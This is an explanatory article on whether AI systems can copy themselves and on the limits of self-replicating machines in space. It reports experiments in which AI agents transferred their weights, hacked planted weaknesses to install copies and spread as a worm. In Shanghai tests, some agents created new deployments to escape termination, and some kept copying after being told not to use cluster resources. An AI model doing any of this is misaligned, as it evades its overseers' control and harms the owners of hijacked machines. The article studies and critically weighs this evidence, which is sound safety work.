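# Can AI Systems Copy Themselves Today, and What Would Limit Self-Replicating Machines Off Earth?

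## What counts as self-replication, for software and for machines

AI agents have copied their own software onto other computers in tests, but no robot has built a copy of itself from raw materials. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task by running commands and using tools. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research, a research group in the United States, in which agents broke into computers, installed copies of themselves and used those copies to attack more machines. Five months later, Zhou and Freeman of the AI company Anthropic reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified evaluations. The most that robots have done is join ready-made modules into a second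 robot.

A system self-replicates when it makes a separate, working copy of itself that can make further copies. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents at Fudan University in Shanghai. They counted a copy as a replica only if it was running, could do everything the original does, and would survive if the original shut down, which rules out a backup file on a disk.

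Much of the vocabulary for self-replicating machines comes from a 1980 NASA summer study. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the study's plan for a lunar factory that would build duplicates of itself. The engineering section, *Feasibility*, distinguishes replication from production (a machine makes goods and stays unchanged), growth (a machine adds to its own mass) and repair. It also proposes a "Fertility Test", in which the replica must build a replica of its own to show that it has inherited the ability to copy.

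The NASA team's list of open questions, *Issues And Concepts For Further Consideration*, includes whether copying a pattern is enough for self-replication or whether a machine must put itself together from atoms. People now use "self-replication" for both, and the two cases differ mainly in how much already exists before the copying starts.

### Copying a program, building a machine

A program copies itself by getting an existing computer to store the same data and run it. People have already mined the ore, refined the silicon, made the chips and connected the power. Programs that copy themselves first appeared in the 1960s, and worms and viruses later spread across personal computers and the internet. Copying a program doesn't create more computers, so the supply of suitable computers limits how many copies can run. A machine that builds another machine has to produce new hardware, so each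 copy requires additional material, energy and factory time.

An AI model is larger than a computer worm, so there is more to copy. Its core is the weights, a file of learned numbers. The smallest models that succeeded in the tests by Pan and colleagues had 14 billion of these numbers, which would fill about 28 gigabytes at two bytes each. Running a trained model to produce output, called inference, requires a computer with enough memory and processing power. The model also needs a scaffold, ordinary software that passes its commands to the operating system and returns the results. To replicate, an agent has to copy both the weights and the scaffold to another computer and start them there.

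An AI agent can copy itself, including its model, only if it can get the model's weights. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but the companies behind most of the strongest models keep the weights on their own servers and give customers access over the internet. Pan and colleagues chose open-weight models because an agent that copied only its scaffold would still depend on the company's server, and both agent and copy would stop if the company switched that server off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the Claude and GPT agents in Palisade's tests could not reach their own weights, so they installed those of Qwen, an open-weight model. That takes many of the same skills as self-replication, but it produces a running copy of Qwen rather than of Claude or GPT.

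These tests mostly measure capability, which is what a system can do when told to, rather than propensity, which is what it tends to do without being told. Pan and colleagues tested capability by telling each of 32 systems to replicate without giving it the steps, and 11 succeeded. They also staged a scenario in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people planned to shut it down, and in some runs it copied itself without being asked. This result bears on propensity, but it is weak evidence of how often agents would copy themselves in ordinary use, because the scenario was built around an approaching shutdown.

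SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* covers an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of one Claude model had competing objectives in a shared programming job and attacked each other with self-copying programs. The job was to translate code from one programming language to another, so the attacks are some evidence about propensity. But the experiment doesn't show a model copying itself, because only the malware replicated.

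### Von Neumann's scheme

According to an old argument, no machine can copy itself. To build a duplicate, the machine would need a description of itself. Because the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Freitas and Gilbreath record a related argument that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. Its example is an assembly line, which can make a car even though no number of cars could make an assembly line.

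The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann answered both in the late 1940s with a design on paper. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, lay it out as four parts. A constructor, A, builds any machine whose description it receives. A copier, B, duplicates any description. A controller, C, switches the other two on and off. The last part is a set of instructions, written f(A + B + C), which describes how to build A, B and C. Replication then goes as follows:

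1. The controller starts the copier, which makes a second set of the instructions.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which reads the instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
3. The machine joins the second set of instructions to the new machine and lets it go.

At the start there was one (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C), and at the end there are two.

The instructions describe A, B and C but not themselves, which avoids an infinite regress. This works because the machine uses the instructions in two ways. The constructor follows them, while the copier duplicates them mark by mark without interpreting them, much as a photocopier can reproduce a blueprint that contains no drawing of itself. Self-replication requires both uses, because without copying, the offspring would be complete except for the instructions it needs to reproduce, and without construction, the machine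 would produce only more copies of the instructions.

The reasoning isn't circular, because von Neumann specified the constructor and copier to work for any machine and only then chose the machine (A + B + C) as the thing to build. The offspring is as complex as the parent, so machines don't always have to make something simpler than themselves. He could also add a description of any other device, D, to the instructions, and the machine would then build D along with each copy of itself. A factory that makes both solar panels and more factories has this form. A random change to the description of D passes to all later generations, which is a kind of heredity.

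Von Neumann wanted to explain heredity. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he regarded copying by itself as trivial, something crystals do, and wanted the logic of copying that can evolve. His constructor is far more general than a working replicator needs to be. The researcher Barry McMullin, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, calls that generality "absurdly overkill" for self-replication alone. A lunar factory, for example, would have to make only the things on its own parts list. Biologists later found that living cells use information in the same two ways as his design: ribosomes read the genetic instructions to build proteins, and other enzymes copy the DNA that carries them.

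An AI model's weights are also used in both ways. An agent can copy the file without understanding the numbers in it, and the new computer then reads the file to run the model. The weights don't contain a plan for building a computer, but the agent doesn't need one as long as it can find a computer that is already running.

### What the surroundings supply

No replicator makes a copy out of nothing. The mathematician John Kemeny, in a passage that Freitas and Gilbreath reprint, pointed out that humans can't either, and that living things are distinctive because they build offspring from "inert matter surrounding" them. It is hard to say how inert that matter has to be. Von Neumann imagined his machine in a sea of spare parts, picking up one at a time, testing it and throwing it back if it was wrong. The parts were supplied to the machine and were already fairly sophisticated, and he knew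 that one could cheat by making them more so. The NASA team's example was a robot that "reproduces" by inserting the one missing fuse into a second robot that is otherwise complete.

A claim of self-replication therefore means little unless we know what the surroundings provided. The NASA study's development plan, in *Feasibility*, can be used as a scale because its later stages provide less help. In Phase A, a robot builds a duplicate from supplied parts and subassemblies, copies its own program into the duplicate and turns it on. In Phase B, it also makes useful products, still from supplied parts. The stages after that take away the supplied parts and then the metal stock. A self-copying program would come one step before Phase A.

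| What the surroundings supply | What the replicator must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A running computer with power | Copy files and start them | A computer worm; an AI agent |
| Finished modules | Find the modules, join them, copy its program across | Phase A |
| Metal bars, ingots and sheets | Also make every part, including parts for the part-making machines | Phase C |
| Rock and sunlight | Also mine, refine, make alloys and chemicals, and collect energy | Phase D |

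The team expected the difficulty to rise steeply at Phase C. Before then, the robot only has to assemble things. In Phase C it must also shape metal, which requires fabrication machines. Because those machines are part of the system, they must be able to make their own parts too. Phase D adds ore-processing plant, which the system must also be able to make.

Some of the help a machine needs to copy itself is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the machine. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* mentions remotely operated robots, made of LEGO blocks, that could assemble copies only by using fixtures already in the workspace.

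### Closure

Closure is the degree to which a system can supply everything its copy needs, and it has four forms. Materials closure means the system can get every element, chemical and alloy in the copy from its surroundings. Energy closure means it can collect enough energy, in the right forms, to do the work. Parts closure means it can make every component. *Are self replicating machines feasible* states the strict form, which also includes all the tools that make the components. Closure in instructions, which engineers usually call information closure, means the system can direct the whole process without outside guidance.

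No known physical law rules out full closure. Freitas and Merkle cite the factories of the United States, which can collectively make more factories, as proof that materials and energy closure are possible, and computer viruses as proof for instructions. Both examples are sound, but they come from different systems. American factories depend on the knowledge and labor of millions of people, and a virus makes no hardware. A fully closed system still takes in sunlight and ore, but it gets them from nearby and handles them itself.

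Designing a factory that can make all its own parts is laborious because filling one gap tends to create another. If the factory cannot make ball bearings, for example, its designers add a bearing machine, which itself has parts the factory cannot make. The NASA team proposed repeating this process and checking each time whether the factory can make every item, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough.

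A common measure of progress is the closure ratio, the share of a copy, usually by mass, that the system makes from local resources. Engineers call the remaining parts vitamins, after the vitamin C that humans need but cannot make. Early studies of manufacturing in space estimated that a ratio of 90 to 96 per cent was attainable, which would leave Earth to supply 4 to 10 per cent of the mass. Those studies looked at factories making particular products, such as solar cells on the Moon, rather than factories making factories.

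Measuring closure by mass, however, can make a design seem closer to full self-replication than it is. Computer chips weigh almost nothing, but Freitas and Merkle estimate that the equipment that makes them has roughly 35,000 times the mass of its product. Making the last fraction of a per cent of a machine's mass may therefore take more machinery than making much of the rest. For this reason, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, who worked out a plan for robotic industry on the Moon in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), judge nearly full closure "vastly easier" than full closure.

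In the same paper, Metzger and colleagues choose not to call their lunar industry a self-replicator. They reserve that term for a self-contained set of machines that builds another complete set somewhere else before the next cycle begins. Their industry would spread specialised plants over many sites, with perhaps a single laboratory making chips for all of them. Its generations would also differ from one another, because the machines sent from Earth would first build a cruder set out of poor materials, and later generations would improve from there. Freitas and Merkle use a broader definition that includes any manufacturing economy that produces all of its own structure, even with people at the controls. The stricter definition is better for judging whether a particular robot has copied itself. The choice matters less for estimating how fast industry could spread off Earth, since closure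 and growth rate constrain a network of factories just as they do a single machine.

### Doubling time

A factory that only makes solar panels adds the same number every year. A factory that makes factories adds more each year than the year before, because the new ones join in. If nothing gets in the way, the total mass after a time t is

M(t) = M₀ × 2^(t/T)

where M₀ is the starting mass and T is the doubling time, the time the mass takes to double. The formula works equally well for the number of copies of a program. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days for an AI replicator living on cheap household devices.

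The first set of machines in the NASA study has a mass of 100 tonnes. If that mass doubled every year, a rate chosen here for easy arithmetic, it would reach 102,400 tonnes after ten years. At a closure ratio of 96 per cent, Earth would have to supply 4 per cent of all the new mass, or about 4,100 tonnes over the decade, half of it in the final year. With a fixed closure ratio, the shipments double as often as the factory does. Metzger and colleagues found the same in their own model, where even the chips become too expensive to launch within a few decades, and they concluded that the Moon would need its own chip-making machines.

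The formula also assumes that every copy keeps copying and always finds what it needs, but designers may not want copying to continue indefinitely. In one layout from the NASA study, each factory builds three replicas and then switches to making products, so the field stops growing after three generations, at 40 factories.

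## How an AI agent copies its own software onto another computer

By early 2025, AI agents that ran on open-weight models could copy themselves onto a second computer if someone gave them access to it. Pan and colleagues demonstrated this in their experiment at Fudan University, in which an agent had to pass four milestones:

1. Log in to the target computer.
2. Transfer the weights and the code of the scaffold.
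3. Install the software that the model depends on, then start a program that loads the weights and answers queries.
4. Start the scaffold and connect it to the model, so that the new agent can accept tasks.

Each of these steps is routine work for a server administrator. The agents had to work out the sequence themselves, carry it out and recover from their own mistakes.

### The Fudan experiment

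The two computers were containers on one physical server. Containers are sealed-off software environments that behave like separate machines. The target had a single GPU (the kind of graphics chip that runs most AI models) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Each agent received the credentials it needed to request the target and a short instruction to replicate itself, but not the procedure. The researchers also left some necessary packages off the list of software to install, so the agent had to notice that they were missing.

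A run succeeded only if the copied model and agent were both running on the target and the copied agent answered a tester's greeting. Runs ended after 40 minutes, or after two hours for models with more than 30 billion parameters (learned numbers). Pan and colleagues based these limits mainly on how long the files took to transfer.

Each of the 32 models had ten runs, and the 11 that copied themselves at least once counted as successful. According to the paper's summary, the success rate rises from 10 per cent at 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent at 123 billion. But size is only a rough guide. In the detailed results, Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in 30 per cent of its runs, and Qwen2.5-32B matched the 70 per cent of Mistral Large, which has almost four times as many parameters. Success rates also rose with scores on LiveBench, a broad test of language models' general ability, with a correlation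 of 0.69. With only ten runs per model, these rates are uncertain, and seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent.

According to the logs, one successful agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B, took 32 steps. It began with a vague plan to get access, start the target and copy itself across. At step 15 it still planned only to start the model with "the correct script", and two steps later it had identified the script. Another, built on Mistral Large, could not at first find the command that starts the model. It corrected a setting, tried the wrong file, read that file to see why it had failed, and searched the folder until it found the right one. Weaker models got stuck more often. Llama 3.3 70B overcame about 90 per cent of the obstacles it met, while Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model that never succeeded, overcame about half the share that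 Mistral Large did.

Pan and colleagues then made it harder for Qwen2.5-72B to copy itself onto the target computer. The agent installed missing software, shut down other programs that occupied the network ports it needed, and deleted files when the disk was too full. It had been told only to replicate, so an agent with legitimate access to a computer may still do damage there while copying itself.

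The newest models in the study date from January 2025, and later ones have surpassed their results. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 11 simplified replication tasks, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025. The leading models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto the new machine and staying there. AISI cautions that success on these tasks does not guarantee success in a real setting.

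### The size of the job

The size of the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Developers usually store a parameter in 16 bits (two bytes) or 8 bits (one byte). A model with 14 billion parameters is near the bottom of the range that succeeded at Fudan. A trillion parameters is a reasonable figure for the largest models today, since *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists an open-weight model of that size, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

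The transfer time is the number of bytes times eight, divided by the connection speed in bits per second. At 16 bits per parameter, the 14-billion-parameter model fills 28 gigabytes, or 224 gigabits, which takes 224 seconds at one gigabit per second. The table assumes the connection runs at full speed throughout.

| Model and precision | Size of weights | Transfer at 100 megabits per second | Transfer at 1 gigabit per second | 80-gigabyte GPUs needed to hold the weights |
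|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, 8 bits | 14 GB | 19 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 14 billion, 16 bits | 28 GB | 37 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 1 trillion, 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 |
| 1 trillion, 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 25 |

The GPU figures are minimums, because a model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. They matter more than the transfer times. A trillion-parameter model would take a day or two to arrive over a home connection, but no home computer could run it at a useful speed. The server in the Fudan experiment had eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, and it would take two such servers to hold the model at 8 bits and four at 16 bits. A computer with too little GPU memory can keep part of the weights in ordinary memory or on disk, but the model then runs much more slowly. Small models can run on far more computers than the most capable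 models can. Pan and colleagues note that a mid-range personal computer can run a 14-billion-parameter model.

Compressing a model's weights reduces the memory it needs. At 8 bits per parameter, Mistral Large's 123 billion parameters would fill 123 gigabytes, too much for the single 80-gigabyte GPU on the target computer in the Fudan experiment. At 4 bits they fill about 62 gigabytes, which fits. The researchers probably used a compressed version, since a file name in the log of one successful run includes "gptq", a compression method. A trillion parameters at 4 bits would still fill 500 gigabytes and need at least seven such GPUs. Compression also tends to reduce accuracy slightly, so an agent that compressed its weights to fit a smaller computer would produce a slightly different model from the original.

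Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each piece of text it produces. This reduces calculation but not the size of the copy. Different pieces of text need different parameters, so the agent has to transfer the whole file, and the new computer normally has to hold all of it in memory.

### Agents that call a company's model

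An agent that uses Claude or GPT has no local file of the model's weights to copy, because the model runs on the company's servers. To get the weights, the agent would have to break into the company's systems and extract what may be terabytes of data.

An AI agent that runs on a company's model can copy everything except the model itself. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running personal agents, stores an agent's character and standing instructions in text files, including one called SOUL. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes. A 14-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter is more than 500,000 times larger. To copy itself, the agent installs OpenClaw on another computer, sends the text files across, supplies an account key that lets the new installation call the company's model, and starts it. The computer doesn't need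 a GPU because the model runs on the company's servers.

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested some of the skills this requires. It gave eight models five tasks each, such as duplicating the agent's code or scheduling a program to restart, and the models succeeded in 26 of the 40 attempts. But only one of the five tasks involved another container, and in that task the agent had to deliver its code without starting it. The result is evidence that models can handle files and background programs, not that they can replicate.

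Researchers disagree about whether copying the text files counts as self-replication. Pan and colleagues say it doesn't, because the copy still depends on the company's server. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) count a new copy of the agent's code and configuration as a replica if only the model's maker can run the model.

There is a good case for counting an agent as self-replicating when it copies its own text files but not the model it uses. The copy keeps running if the original stops, and it can make further copies. It depends on a model that somebody else runs, but every software replicator depends on computers and electricity that somebody else provides, so the difference is one of degree. Because the agent doesn't have to copy the model, this is the easiest form of replication for an AI agent.

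A company that serves a model can refuse requests from every agent that depends on it, but nobody can cut off copies that carry their own weights this way. Even a copy that depends on a company's model could keep running after losing access, because OpenClaw works with many models and the copy could switch to another, including an open-weight one.

The agent may behave quite differently after such a switch. Liu and colleagues gave four models the same SOUL file and exposed each to 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. One model followed none of them, one followed 4, and the other two followed 10 each. The text files alone therefore don't determine what a copy will do. In the same study, some agents also rewrote their own SOUL files during 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and any copy made afterwards would inherit the changes.

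### Copying that nobody asked for

The Fudan researchers mostly told agents to replicate. A group at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory instead gave agents a job in which more copies would be useful, without mentioning copying. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which the agent faced heavy load. Zhang and colleagues added a test in which the agent's service was threatened with termination, and Liu and colleagues published the same results in February 2026. The three publications share authors and tables, so they are one set of experiments, not three independent confirmations.

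Each agent ran as a service on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, a program that runs services across a group of computers and starts or stops instances of them on request. In the load test, the agent had to keep its request queue and response time within a healthy range. The researchers then simulated a surge in demand. To complete the task, the agent had to bring the number of its running instances to three and check that the load had returned to normal.

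In the termination test, the agent had to keep its service available while an automated process removed instances of the service to free up resources. Adding instances to the same deployment (a group that Kubernetes manages as a unit) helped only briefly, because the process kept removing them. To complete the task, the agent had to create a separate deployment, which the researchers called an escape.

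The researchers ran each model ten times in each test. They also recorded "overuse", meaning that an agent created more than the task required. All figures in the table are percentages of runs.

| Model | Load: copied itself | Load: overuse | Termination: copied itself | Termination: escaped | Termination: overuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
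| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 30 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 10 | 90 | 20 | 60 |
| o4-mini | 90 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 50 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 21 configurations in the full results, 18 started at least one copy in each test. Some configurations are the same model with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. Escapes were much rarer than copying. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, kept setting its shrinking deployment back to nine instances and never tried anything else. These rates are for models from mid-2025 or earlier. Liu and colleagues tested newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for other risks, but their replication results don't include them.

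Some models copied themselves far more than others. In every load run, Claude Sonnet 4 created exactly two new instances, which gave it the three it needed. Qwen2.5-72B created 66 over its ten runs. Under threat of termination, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged nine unneeded copies per run, though the number varied greatly between runs (the standard deviation was also about nine).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a threat to an agent's survival can make it copy itself aggressively, even if it showed no such tendency in calmer conditions. Their main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose overuse rate rose from 0 per cent under load to 70 per cent under threat of termination. But the two rates seem to measure different things. In the load test, overuse meant more than three instances. In the termination test, the researchers describe it as unnecessary deployment, and Qwen2.5-72B scored zero even though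 it repeatedly requested nine instances. Part of the increase may therefore come from the change in definition.

The paper also argues that step-by-step reasoning makes agents more restrained. In the load test, Qwen3-8B ran too many instances in five of ten runs with reasoning and seven of ten without. Qwen3-32B did so in eight runs with reasoning and all ten without. Differences of two runs in ten could easily be chance, but the logs give the idea some support. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B added one instance, saw no improvement and checked whether the new instance was working before adding more. With reasoning off, it went straight to five instances.

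### Is this just routine administration?

The objection that the load test measured routine administration is largely right, since administrators add instances to overloaded services every day and many clusters do it automatically. In one typical run, the agent looked up which deployment it belonged to, raised the number of instances from one to two, waited 30 seconds, saw no improvement and raised it to three. Kubernetes did the copying, so the agent, unlike those at Fudan, did not have to transfer any weights or start a model server. Shanghai AI Lab also instructed agents to begin by reading an operations manual, and an agent that started no copies would have failed at its job. A copying rate of 100 per cent in this test is therefore evidence of competent administration, but hardly any evidence of a propensity to self-replicate.

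Overuse is somewhat better evidence, because the task gave agents no reason to run ten instances when three were enough. But some of the overuse was a mistake. In one run, Qwen3-8B picked the first deployment on a list instead of its own and increased it to ten instances. The extra instances were not copies of the agent, though the researchers present this as overuse.

The termination test is harder to dismiss because the cluster was removing instances to deal with a shortage of resources, and an agent that sets up a new deployment overrides that decision. A careful administrator would first ask whoever is responsible for the cluster. But the instruction described continuous availability as the agent's "primary mission" and did not forbid new deployments. The results show that some agents will get around a shutdown when their assigned job is to keep a service running. They don't show that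 the agents value their own survival, since they might have done the same for a database. Comparing these results with a test in which the same agents protect some other program would help show whether they were preserving themselves or just doing the assigned job.

The strongest evidence against the objection comes from a variation on the load test. Shanghai AI Lab added a sentence telling agents that they were "not permitted to consume or interfere with any cluster resources", which rules out starting another instance. Of the four models tested this way, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and o4-mini did so in two runs out of ten, down from nine. But Qwen3-32B, with reasoning off, still copied itself in nine runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in all ten. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but their table shows that only Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

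Using resources after an explicit prohibition goes beyond routine administration, but it may have a simple explanation. The agents had to restore the service and had no obvious way to do so within the rules. Some restored it by using the prohibited resources, and others obeyed the prohibition and failed.

The researchers then threatened to shut down and replace any agent that failed. With this threat, o4-mini copied itself in three of ten runs, up from two, which they interpret as a sign that self-preservation can override a constraint. One extra run is too small a difference to support that interpretation, and the other three models copied themselves as often as before.

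All of these agents had broad permission to change the cluster. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that large companies usually restrict such access, but argue that individual developers and small teams often don't. Their results apply best to an agent that someone has given full control of a small cluster and left unsupervised.

AISI reports no evidence yet of models attempting to self-replicate spontaneously. The Shanghai results contradict this only if copying counts as spontaneous when it helps with an assigned job. The same applies to the Fudan scenario in which an agent copied itself before a planned shutdown. Nobody told that agent to replicate, but Pan and colleagues had asked it to "maintain the system's persistent operation" during an upgrade, and running a second copy was one way to do that.

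## How copies find new computers and keep running

An AI agent that can copy itself only onto a computer someone gives it will not spread far. To spread, it has to keep finding machines with enough memory for the model and electricity that somebody pays for. Its copies also have to make more copies before anyone repairs or wipes their machines. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built a set of replication tests at AISI, divide replication into obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new computers and staying there for long periods.

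A copy could rent a computer. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, put the price of an A100, a data-center GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, at $1 to $2 an hour. Running a copy on one for a year would therefore cost roughly $9,000 to $17,500, which the copy would have to earn or find somebody to pay. A copy on a hijacked machine pays no rent, because the owner covers the hardware and electricity, but the owner has good reason to remove it. Three research groups tested copying onto hijacked machines in 2026.

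### From one GPU server to the next

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the experiment that Euronews and The Decoder reported. In each run, one container on a GPU server held an agent, and a second container ran a small web application with one weakness that the researchers had planted. The agent had to break in, copy a model and its scaffold across, and start them. A run succeeded if the copied model answered queries. The researchers named the target in the instructions, so the agent did not have to search for one.

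| Model directing the attack | Model it installed | Successes, leaving out refusals | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
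| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |

The 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 is its success rate at breaking in and installing Qwen, whose weights the researchers had placed on the first machine. The best result for a model copying itself is the 33 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B, which needed only one A100. That figure comes from 48 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 22 to 47 per cent.

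Refusals matter more for a population of copies than for a single test, because a copy that refuses makes no further copies. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124. But refusals are weak protection, because Air and colleagues found that the Qwen models' refusals were inconsistent and depended on the task description, and anyone with an open-weight model can train the refusals away.

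Success rates rose quickly from one generation of models to the next. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, and Opus 4.6 came out nine months later. Most of the difference came from the copying step. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in every run, but Opus 4 produced a working model in only 6 per cent of runs and Opus 4.5 in 16 per cent. Qwen3.5-122B took control in 64 per cent of its runs and finished in 19 per cent. It lost the most runs when it handed the copying to a second agent, which often never started or could not find the model's files.

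The researchers also tested whether a copy could make the next copy. They rented four computers from three providers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first. It copied itself to the second computer, the copy there attacked the third, and the next copy attacked the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy could still continue. However, they had set up each machine so that the agent could reach the next target by name. If each step succeeded 33 per cent of the time, without retries, only about one chain in 27 would complete all three steps.

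In a more controlled version with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19 per cent for the first copy to 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third. That could mean copies get worse at copying, but each step also had a different weakness to find, so the experiment can't show how much each factor contributed to the drop.

### A worm in a simulated company

The Palisade agents attacked one named machine at a time. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues released an agent into a whole network and let it choose its targets. The group, based mainly at the University of Toronto, built an isolated virtual network of 33 machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time, using an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

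Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU. On the others, the worm installed its scaffold and sent its queries to a model running elsewhere. A machine with little memory can therefore host a copy as long as another machine in the population can run the model. If one model server fails, the copies that relied on it switch to another.

On average, the worm started copies on 20.4 machines in a week, or 62 per cent of the network, and it reached half the network in about five days. Some copies were seven generations removed from the first. Because the worm could rewrite its own code, and sometimes did after a failure, the researchers inspected the machines directly, as well as checking its logs, to confirm that a copy was running.

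Each attempt had three stages: finding the machine's weakness, using it to take control, and starting a copy. For published software flaws, the success rates at these stages were 80, 52 and 88 per cent, which multiply to an overall rate of about 37 per cent. For other weaknesses, such as misconfigured software, the first two rates were 83 and 55 per cent, which raises the overall rate to 40 per cent. An attempt on a typical machine therefore produced a copy a little more than one time in three.

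The first two rates in each product are averages over machines. Averaged over attempts instead, the rate for taking control was 44 per cent. This average gives difficult machines more weight because the worm kept returning to them. The overall success rate is 32 per cent if the 44 per cent covers only attempts that had found the weakness, and 39 per cent if it covers every attempt. Both are close to the 37 per cent for published flaws. The worm still reached 62 per cent of the network because other copies retried machines that earlier attempts had failed to take.

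The 88 per cent figure for starting a copy depended on help from Guan and colleagues. The model kept making errors when it wrote its own installation commands, so they gave it ready-made tools to package its code, install the necessary software and launch the copy. The model handled cases where the tools failed.

The main runs also skipped the hardest part of the copying, which is installing the model on a new GPU machine. To run several networks at once on 30 GPUs, the researchers processed all the worm's requests to the model on a shared pool of GPUs. They tested installation separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts, or 69 per cent. Using that figure instead of the 88 per cent lowers the chance that an attempt produces a copy with its own model from 37 to about 29 per cent.

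The worm spread at a roughly constant rate at first, about three machines a day, and then slowed down. When every copy makes more copies, the spread should accelerate. A likely reason it didn't is that the copies competed for a shared pool of computing power, and new copies added nothing to that pool. The network was also small, and by the end only the difficult machines remained. For both reasons, the five days the worm took to reach half the network cannot be used to estimate a doubling time for a larger one.

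### Copies on household devices

GPU servers are expensive, and their owners tend to watch them. Zhou and Freeman studied a much larger supply of computers, the TV boxes, smart ovens and other cheap devices that people connect to the internet and forget. They tested different parts of the problem in separate experiments.

The first obstacle is memory. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes because no single box could hold it. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of a word), so a 300-word reply would take about 17 minutes. *Claude团队又搞事*, from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that people, rather than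 an agent, set up this arrangement.

In another experiment, agents had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. An agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, succeeded on eight of nine hardware types, though it was installing Llama 3.1 8B rather than a copy of itself. When each agent left notes for the next, the success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 per cent in later ones, 量子位 reports. The weights stayed the same, so a population of copies could get better at spreading without further training. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not help, apparently because the small model failed to ask useful questions.

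The third experiment tested the full cycle of finding a machine, getting in, installing a model and moving on. It used eight cloud computers behind a firewall, all running software that imitates Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle. Smaller ones could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

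The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the limits that Zhou and Freeman state. The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, so the result is an upper bound on real-world success. They were also too small to run GLM-5.2, so it ran on a separate server and directed the copying from there. It again installed Llama 3.1 8B on the devices. The installed models could not have carried on without the server, so the experiment shows GLM-5.2 spreading a smaller model rather than copying itself.

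Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, and a rough calculation supports this. Guan and colleagues' worm needed hundreds of replies from its model for each target. If each copy takes 300 replies of 500 tokens (both assumed figures), a model running at 0.39 tokens per second needs about four and a half days to produce them.

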